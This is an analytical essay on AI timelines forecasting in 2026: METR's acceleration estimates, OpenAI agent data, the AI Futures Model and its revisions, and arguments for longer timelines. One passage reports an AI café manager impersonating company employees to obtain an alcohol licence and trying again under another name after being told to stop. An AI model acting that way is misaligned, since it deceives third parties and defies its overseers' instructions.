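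The size of the acceleration matters just as much. If AI causes 80% of the increase and algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, the second step gives an uplift of about 6 for a true acceleration of 1.9. For 1.4, the figure METR found with all developers' models, it gives 2.7, close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output in the spring. So 1.4 would mean that uplift has hardly changed since then, while 1.9 would mean that it has more than doubled in about half a year.

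Cotra's third step is also puzzling because it would require the labour uplift from AI to keep rising rapidly. Suppose that research inputs (labour and experiment compute combined) used to have to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. At 2.5 times that pace, inputs must grow 5.7-fold a year. Growth in staff and computing power still only doubles inputs each year, so AI must supply the remaining factor of 2.8, which takes an eightfold annual rise in labour uplift. Starting from 6.3, uplift would have to reach about 10 after three months, 18 after six and 50 after a year.

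An uplift of 50 is hard to believe. If Anthropic has progressed at double speed since October 2025, either AI became the main cause only recently or ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as this example assumes. METR's view that other factors helped early on fits the first explanation. dprkay similarly guesses that the speedup was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two times only recently.

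### What OpenAI's researchers get from agents

If AI has sped up research this much at Anthropic, it should be having a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are about as good. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity, since research has many possible bottlenecks.

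In a follow-up published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish a task without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may be due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

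OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a maintainer two to four hours, which is roughly consistent with the horizon of about a work week that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. METR times people who are new to the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Forty hours of a newcomer's time would therefore be roughly two to eight hours of a maintainer's.

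The success rate also depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. By Cotra's formula, with labour and compute counting equally, agents would make up for losing 40% of the staff if they gave the rest an uplift of 1.7, and for losing 30% of the compute at an uplift of 1.4. These answers are hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues. Still, researchers who really worked ten times as fast with agents ought to offer far more.

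The forum user Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's figures should make forecasters trust METR's conclusion less. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so its researchers should be getting a similar boost from AI unless the two companies automate research in very different ways. The comparison isn't exact, since METR estimated how fast models improved, while OpenAI's figures mostly describe activity. But it is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's acceleration applies to the whole industry.

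### A single jump or a late start

Mythos, the largest family of Claude models, arrived in spring 2026 and scored far above its predecessors. A single jump like this can make a fitted trend line steeper even if progress is no faster after the jump than before it.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a jump at Mythos fits the public models, but argues that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included, because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the line was still about 1.6 times as steep afterwards as before. So a jump probably explains only part of the speedup, though the later slope is estimated from only a few models.

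Another explanation, that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, is harder to rule out. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models appeared in 2024. The forum user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that this speedup was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

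Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If coding agents had caused a second speedup on top of the first, the industry's leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were too weak at the time. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both companies' speedups, and that Anthropic's came later.

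METR's results give this idea some support. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers is what we would expect if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up, and METR agrees that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR's explanation is possible, but it requires AI to have become the main cause just as those other factors faded, leaving the overall pace about the same. Nostalgebraist's explanation is simpler because it requires only one cause.

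In METR's favour, it saw detailed evidence about the current causes and knew what the company had changed in its training. Its staff also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The next year or so should help to distinguish the two explanations. If AI is the main cause, progress in OpenAI's models should accelerate a second time as its agents improve, and progress in Anthropic's should keep accelerating. If Anthropic only started late, both companies should stay near their present pace.

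Hiring may also have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes named it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

### Whether experiments limit the feedback

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would require faster researchers to keep producing faster progress, even though experiments still take time and chips.

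Cotra's formula assumes that extra labour can always partly replace experiments, for example when researchers choose better tests or find bugs before a run starts. If labour and experiments have equal weights, a hundredfold uplift would make algorithms improve ten times as fast. But if each new idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, researchers will soon spend their time waiting for results, and further uplift will add nothing.

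Kwa notes that computing power is also tripling every year and calculates that research would go about five times as fast if compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5. But compute was already growing quickly before AI helped much, and that growth mostly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. More compute can keep research going at the same pace without accelerating it. The feedback will grow stronger only if AI gets more out of each experiment or helps build chips faster.

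Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can again see only the conclusion.

Grendel1209 found in OpenAI's data a possible sign of a bottleneck. After July, researchers used agents about ten times as much and changed far more code, but the number of experiments each ran nearly levelled off. A shortage of computing power could explain this pattern, but so could agents writing code that the research didn't need, or researchers running fewer but larger experiments.

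OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less than that, but its spending can't keep growing 62% a month for long. Some of the recent speedup may therefore come from using many more agents, and that growth will run out sooner than improvements in the models will.

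The feedback could also stall because AI is improving fastest at well-specified tasks. Progress on these tasks helps most with engineering, and researchers still have to decide which ideas deserve a large training run. AECI measures well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far gains on them carry over to other work. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of the company's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

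In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised AI agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

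## How forecasting models turn this evidence into dates

To turn a longer time horizon or a larger uplift into a date, forecasters have to decide what value of each measure a milestone requires and how the trend will change on the way there. The AI Futures Project builds both decisions into the AI Futures Model, a simulation it released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026. Within three months of the revision, METR's report on Anthropic implied a speedup that had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the model.

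### How the model simulates progress

The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In each run, a leading AI company buys more chips and improves its algorithms, which raises effective compute and makes its AI better at coding. The AI then adds to the company's coding labour, which speeds up research and improves the algorithms further. The AI Futures Project converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 it started from 161 points and a growth rate of 15 points a year.

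In the group's model, AI takes over coding tasks along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The group sets the curve's ceiling slightly above 100% of tasks so that AI eventually masters all of them. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which the group finds unrealistic.

Once AI has automated coding, the pace of AI progress depends more on the AI's research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The model assumes that taste improves as effective compute grows, at a rate each forecaster chooses. Kokotajlo uses a rate of 3 and Lifland uses 2.3. Lifland raised his from 2.1 after early results from an unpublished test by P-Zero Research persuaded him that taste was improving faster than he had assumed.

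Before August, the simulated company benefited from better algorithms as soon as it found them. It now has to train a new model first, which makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

Each forecaster chooses a range of plausible values for every parameter. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of dates. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. Halstead's version gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland allows more time before the Automated Coder, partly because training data may run short, and less time after it, because the model leaves out that AI could also speed up chip design and production.

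### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model's dates depend on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Nobody can measure this before one exists, so the group estimates it from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift.

The time-horizon method was the only one in the December version. The forecaster picks the length of task an Automated Coder could complete and extends METR's trend until it reaches that length. The group admits that nobody knows which length is right, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last. METR (2026) found that changing the parameter for this could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

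To get a date from revenue, the forecaster guesses how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Suppose the guess is ten times its present revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points in the past, so at that rate the company would be 15 points, or one year, away. If revenue grows more slowly, at the five- to sevenfold a year that the forecasters now expect, it would take 14 to 17 months.

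The group gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much more productive AI makes a company's software engineers. The forecaster enters the current uplift and how fast it is rising. These determine the shape of the automation curve, which the model uses to calculate when AI alone could do all the coding. Time horizons are easier to measure, but the group prefers coding uplift because the group is less uncertain about the uplift an Automated Coder implies than about the corresponding time horizon or revenue.

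The model runs separately under each method, and each forecaster mixes the three sets of dates according to their own weights.

### Working out a date from uplift

A simplified version of the uplift method fits on one line. It assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

months to arrival = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Here *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift corresponding to an Automated Coder, and *d* is the number of months the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were *U* = 2, *A* = 20, and *d* = 5. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, the date Lifland and colleagues published for these inputs.

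The table shows how the date changes with today's uplift and the doubling time, counting from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift today | Doublings needed | Date if the gain doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

All of these inputs are defensible. The lowest uplift is METR's result for the original developers in its second trial, which METR thinks is too low. The highest is what Anthropic's staff reported in April. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after also considering Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour, which he expected to be lower than the figure for coding alone.

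The choice of threshold matters less. The Automated Coder's uplift is about 32 in the full model, but using 32 instead of 20 as the threshold adds only three and a half months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where reasonable people can choose thresholds many doublings apart.

The doubling time is the weakest input. According to Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is uplift minus one, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had a sense that the gain was growing more slowly.

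The group argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this hardly affects the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. That is true if staff overstate the gain by a constant factor. But if they overstate their total speed by half, the reported uplift of 1.25 was really 0.83, which leaves no gain to double. The two surveys also aren't very comparable, because the earlier one covered only heavy users of Claude Code.

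Kokotajlo became more confident when the three methods agreed, because he had chosen his parameters before seeing the dates they produced. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be, because he chose all the inputs and the same simulation handled the rest. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen values that fit its existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift parameters.

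### Curves that reach infinity

The group's older model, published with *AI 2027*, drew heavy criticism on forums in 2025. The most detailed criticism came from a blogger called titotal, who objected especially to the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

The effect is larger than it sounds. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months.

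| Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 35 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 80 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 229 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time, the horizon reaches infinity after 40 months. The starting point hardly affects this date. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand, so if today's AI could manage only tasks a thousand times shorter, the date would be just nine months later. METR's measurements of current AI therefore can't contribute much to the forecast.

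The group reasonably replies that people can keep working on a project of any length, so an AI that could match them would have no maximum horizon, and the trend would have to become steeper than exponential to get there. But this doesn't show that the steepening has begun, or that 10% is the right amount. On the three measures where Epoch AI found a speedup, including METR's time horizons, two straight lines did best overall. For time horizons, that means exponential growth has been faster since reasoning models appeared, with no need for a curve that keeps steepening.

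Critics also complained that the calculations made the authors' opinions look like measurements. One defender of *AI 2027* conceded that parts of its technical supplement may have communicated "too much objectivity", and said nobody should treat such beliefs as the result of a simple extrapolation. Another replied that a simple version works well enough. He or she argued that an AI able to finish a year-long research project would more or less have automated AI research, and that METR's trend gives a date for that without much tuning.

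The December 2025 model still relied on time horizons. One of its builders said they wanted to use other methods too but ran out of time before the launch. Two months later, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggested that time horizon was too poorly defined to settle how quickly doublings get easier, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of dates. METR's model is simpler because it treats coding and research taste as a single skill, but it can't show how much faster progress might become once AI has superhuman taste.

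The AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred method in August, so the criticism seems to have improved the model, but the forecasts still depend on judgement. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his horizon requirement because one AI model impressed him, and in August he chose a doubling time partly out of respect for colleagues. The forecasting model's dates are therefore best read as one forecaster's beliefs, worked out consistently. Readers can substitute their own beliefs on the model's website.

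Sarma and colleagues want outside bodies to test influential models of this kind as rigorously as climate models are tested. They would challenge the main assumptions, show how much each one affects the result, and compare old predictions with what happened. The AI Futures Project does some of this itself, but it can't independently review its own work.

### Measuring events against *AI 2027*

The group also has a method that needs no simulation. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make their scenario as concrete and quantitative as possible, so they can compare the pace of real events with it. A pace of 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

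In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, and revised this to about 75% in July. The estimate depends partly on how they average. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the group's range was 70% to 90%.

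To get a date, the group stretches the rest of the scenario by the same proportion. The scenario starts in April 2025. AI fully automates coding after 21 months and reaches superintelligence later in 2027. At 75% of that pace, automating coding would take 28 months.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
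| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Kokotajlo moved his August date for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of this comparison.

The average gives very different predictions the same weight. Critics of the 65% figure pointed out that by the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the total. Revenue, by contrast, later exceeded the scenario's prediction. The group's biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, which has no direct effect on how fast AI improves. One member agreed that perhaps they should have left public attention out, which would have given an earlier date.

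Stretching the scenario also assumes that the gaps between its later events will lengthen by the same factor. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay those events unless AI speeds up research enough to compensate. The scenario's rapid progress in 2027 depends on AI doing much of the research, so the low figure for uplift is a bigger problem than the average suggests.

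### The model's failure in November 2026

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. That figure had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

When the group used its model to approximate the trend in *AI 2027*, progress reached that speed around April 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR's estimate was therefore five months ahead of the scenario. At the 75% pace the group had measured in July, it should have been about eight months behind.

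It is hard to see how AI's contribution to research could go from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it so quickly. That contribution may have jumped in the autumn, or the group's earlier estimates may have been much too low. METR's 80% guess, which outsiders can't check, may also be too high.

If the 1.7 figure is right, the group overcorrected its old model. The AI Futures Project had said that the December 2025 model gave dates three to five years later than its predecessor largely because it projected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In November, Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the model's parameters and structure, but they called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion.

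The forecasters also had to produce new dates before they understood the failure. Most of their methods are simple extrapolations to the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
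| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates for research taste differ because only one of them allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The dates for uplift per ECI point differ because the group tried two assumptions about how much AI was already helping a year ago. Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback also points to 2027, if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating.

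The filtered model gives the earliest date, but its method is a reason for caution. The group used the parameter ranges from August, kept only the runs in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons and then give bad dates.

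In the median of those runs, AI's research taste matched a typical researcher's by September 2026, which already looks doubtful. There is some support for it in P-Zero's early results, where Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on checkable tests of taste. But OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about their agents' research judgement, and METR found none of the AI-designed benchmarks in its test useful.

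The group also tried keeping only runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, which gave later dates. In runs that match only the November figure, the speedup tends to start lower and rise faster, so the extra condition removes some of the runs with the fastest acceleration.

Filtering also takes the 1.7 as given. Suppose that a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speedup is real, and thinks that METR would report such a result 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. The report should then raise the forecaster's estimate from 4% to 40%. If METR would report it wrongly only 1% of the time, the estimate should rise to 77%. Either is a huge change, but neither justifies ignoring every run without the speedup. (A forecaster who already suspected that the model was too conservative would start above 4% and end higher.)

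Tadepalli gives two reasons to think that the true figure is lower. First, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If experiment compute were twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift, according to a formula from Greenblatt. Anthropic would have good reason to increase experiment compute, because researchers who work faster can use more of it. Second, Tadepalli calculates that the uplift implied by OpenAI's staff survey would make progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He thinks the real effect is slightly larger. If he is right, the August model may not have failed.

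The straight-line extrapolation of research taste avoids some of this dispute. It relies on how fast Anthropic's models have improved recently, which outsiders can partly check, and doesn't depend on AI having caused the speedup. It still puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. But it assumes that research taste rises with scores on well-specified tasks, and the group has little data on that relationship.

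## Arguments for longer timelines

Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assume that AI's fast progress on well-specified tasks will soon bring good research judgement too. Many people with longer timelines doubt this. Others think that AI companies will run short of chips or power, or that the economy will take years to absorb even very capable AI. Slow absorption would delay only AI's economic effect, while the other obstacles would delay the capability itself.

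### Messy work

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results can be checked. A manager's decisions may take months to have any effect, and even then nobody may know whether a different decision would have worked better. Wiblin considers this the strongest case against early AGI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord points out that an AI learning to run a profitable café by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

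Several organisations have tried AI on this kind of work. The table gives the results Wiblin had collected by July 2026, starting with the most clearly specified tasks.

| Trial | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work, using thousands of disorganised files | The best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
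| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against more than $60,000 for a good human player |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as raising money and organising events | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at an event in a San Francisco park |
| Andon Labs café in Stockholm | Run a real café | $10,378 of sales in two months, while the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 |
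| Andon Labs shop in San Francisco | Run a real shop | The bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months |

When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of the tasks. People graded those answers, whereas AI models graded the recent ones and may have been more generous. But less than a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the models have clearly improved. AA-Briefcase also tests office work, but a model has to work out what matters before it can start. Its 3% score is harsh because it counts only tasks the model completed in full, and models did many individual parts well.

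The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and found suppliers of electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. If all the sales went through its bank account, the café spent about $26,000 and took in $10,000. Some of that spending was probably the cost of opening, and most new cafés run by people fail too, so it is hard to say how much of the loss Mona caused.

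Luna, the Claude-based manager of the San Francisco shop, handled daily operations fairly well but hardly thought about long-term strategy. High rent caused most of the shop's losses. Models made a similar mistake on Vending-Bench, where they rarely stopped to work out how to make the most money. (The simulation is a flawed test of this, because it rewards cut-throat tactics that developers have trained some newer models to avoid.)

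The best reply is that AI is getting better at messy work too, which Wiblin sums up as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". The typical result on Vending-Bench rose from $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, and at that rate would pass $60,000 in another nine months or so. Early models in the AI Village forgot what they were doing, while recent ones mostly spend too long planning.

Nobody knows whether the gap between well-specified and messy work is closing, because no common scale covers both. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between them in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the best agents' papers. That is good evidence of a gap, but a single trial can't show that the gap is growing. Naam's comparison of forecast time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data is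 more relevant to that claim, though it also has problems.

This argument has held up better in 2026 than most of the others. It is supported by Epoch AI's November test, in which the models failed at the work of Epoch's own staff. If messy work stays hard for AI, both AGI and its economic effects will arrive later. The Automated Coder would be delayed much less, because so much of coding can be checked.

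### Learning on the job

A model largely stops learning when its developer finishes training it. It can read notes about earlier work, but six months of a colleague's corrections won't improve it the way they would a new employee. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI would struggle to take over whole jobs until it could learn on the job like this. *Broad Timelines* gives 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person.

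Yet coding agents became useful in late 2025 without any obvious progress on this ability, though AI may still need it to replace an experienced employee. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030.

METR's comparison of contractors with the maintainers of its code gives a rough idea of how much experience matters. The contractors were slower by the equivalent of 9 to 17 months of AI progress at the recent rate, which is a real delay but much shorter than a decade. However, the estimate comes from a few software problems, and experience may matter more in jobs that depend on personal relationships.

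Ord thinks even a superintelligent AI could lack experience. He compares it to a brilliant graduate who may have more potential than anyone else at a newspaper but still starts in an entry-level job. Running Apple takes knowledge of the company's culture, the trust of colleagues and some experience of business cycles. He estimates that an AI might need anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, and simulations could help, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

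Ord presents this mainly as a delay to the economic effects, since he grants that the AI is already superintelligent. But under the AI Futures Project's definitions, it could also delay the capability itself. Top-Expert-Dominating AI gets only three months to prepare, so an AI that needed six months to learn many remote jobs would not qualify. The argument matters less for the Superhuman AI Researcher, because many AI experiments give results within days or weeks.

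### Wiblin's four open questions

In July 2026 Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year and thought AI could plausibly automate all of AI research and development in 2028. He also saw "a very real chance" of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s, for four reasons:

- Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might have to match the most brilliant researchers, or it might manage with mediocre judgement, great speed and a huge number of copies.
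- Models may lack important abilities that are hard to train, such as learning from few examples, handling unfamiliar situations and having original ideas.
- Training on checkable tasks may do little to improve AI at other work.
- Automating AI research may not speed it up much, because experiments would still need computing power. Replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might only double the pace of research, or it might multiply it by 10 or 20.

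All four would delay the capability, and the economic effects along with it. Events since July have weakened some of them.

Of the arguments for longer timelines, the doubt that AI can produce original ideas has weakened the most. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. Some of the more doubtful panellists thought this would take a completely new kind of AI system. Even in July 2026, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. Two months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

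Ord's version of the doubt is narrower, and nothing has refuted it so far. He is more impressed by a new branch of mathematics than by a difficult proof. Claude Shannon's information theory, for example, let people ask questions that nobody could have stated before. Mathematicians had already posed the famous problems that AI solved in the autumn. Ord accepts that AI may also learn to invent theories.

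Models' improvement on GDPval gives some reason to think that training on checkable tasks helps with other work, because GDPval includes tasks a computer can't easily mark, such as writing a lawyer's memo or a broker's report. But developers may have trained their models directly on similar tasks, so the improvement doesn't show how much skill carried over from code and mathematics. Wiblin suspects that AI companies know more about this than they have published.

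METR's report on Anthropic makes the low end of Wiblin's range for automated research look too pessimistic. Anthropic's pace of progress has already roughly doubled while people still lead most of its research, though AI's contribution to that increase is disputed. The number of skills AI needs to improve itself is as uncertain as it was in July.

### Chips, power, data and money

Some LEAP panellists expected progress to slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in summer 2025 the average expert gave a 28% chance that progress by the end of 2030 would most resemble a "slow" scenario, with AI not much better than it already was, and a 23% chance that it would most resemble a "rapid" one. Panellists with low forecasts for the FrontierMath test often argued that the fastest progress was over. The median expert expected the best score to rise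 from about 29% at the time to 75% by 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

The panel made a similar mistake about coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best model would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, by solving 5 of the 15 problems. Earlier models had already solved 3 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks. Even so, a general expectation that progress is about to flatten is no longer a sound basis for forecasts.

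Physical limits are a better argument, because they would mostly take effect later. The world's AI computing power has been tripling every year, partly because chipmakers have moved production from phones, games and ordinary computers to AI. But by Wiblin's figures, the number of machines that print advanced chips grows only about 20% a year. Suppose AI uses a tenth of all advanced chips today, and AI companies double their purchases every year while total output grows by 20%. After four years AI would take 77% of the chips, and in the fifth year it would need more than the industry could make. From then on, purchases could grow only as fast as output.

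Wiblin expects that AI will use a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030, and thinks progress will probably slow after that unless something new sustains it. Better chip designs and more efficient algorithms would help. The argument hardly affects a forecast of 2027 or 2028, but it is a good reason to expect a long wait if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s.

Electricity could become scarce too. One LEAP panellist called energy "the chief bottleneck to AI progress", and others worried about permits, cooling water and transmission lines. The median expert expected AI's share of American electricity to rise from about 1% to 7% by 2030. If American AI computing power tripled every year for five years, it would grow 243-fold, so under the panel's forecast each unit of electricity would have to support about 35 times as much computing. Chip designers probably can't improve efficiency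 that much, so either growth will slow or the forecast is much too low.

The panel's forecast may well be too low, given its record on mathematics and coding. More optimistic panellists pointed to technology companies' huge investments and to federal land leased for data centres. But most of the experts' past errors were about how quickly software would improve, and building new power lines takes longer.

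Ord adds that people produce new training data slowly. A year's new books and scientific papers are a tiny amount compared with everything already written. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem for tasks with checkable results, but it isn't yet a good substitute for years of experience in messy jobs. A shortage of data would therefore probably prolong the gap described above.

The financial arguments for longer timelines have weakened most. In LEAP's 2025 survey, some panellists argued that AI spending was unsustainable because companies were losing so much on their main AI businesses. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 counts against this. Redwood Research's findings on cost per task also led Wiblin to drop his January argument that ever longer answers would make AI too expensive to use. But investment can't grow this fast indefinitely, and a long fall in AI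 shares could slow it sooner.

Shortages of chips, power or money would slow training and experiments, which would delay advances in AI capabilities. They would also delay the economic effects, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to build it. Even an AI able to do every office job couldn't transform the economy if there were only enough chips to run a few thousand copies.

### Slow adoption

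Like people with short timelines, Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Two of the three made an earlier version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they weren't predicting a small effect.

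LEAP's forecasts for medicine show how long such delays could last. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. One panellist put the median time to get through the approval process at over ten years. On that schedule, a drug designed by AI in 2027 would reach patients in about 2037, however good AI had become in the meantime.

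Business surveys also suggest that AI's effects are arriving slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cited Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. The figure is above 60% for computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that hadn't risen despite enormous improvements in models. But the survey counted how many companies saw an effect, so it could miss growing profits at companies that already saw one.

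People who expect faster change reply that very capable AI should be easier to adopt than today's tools. An employer who can hand a whole job to AI, as they would to a remote worker, may not need to redesign the company around it. New firms could also replace old ones that are slow to change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert expected this by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033.

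A tiny company would still need regulators' approval for a new drug, but Kapoor and colleagues think the resulting delay could change. They want to find out whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and how regulators could work faster. Their argument is therefore partly a list of possible reforms, and the economic effects would arrive sooner if governments adopted them.

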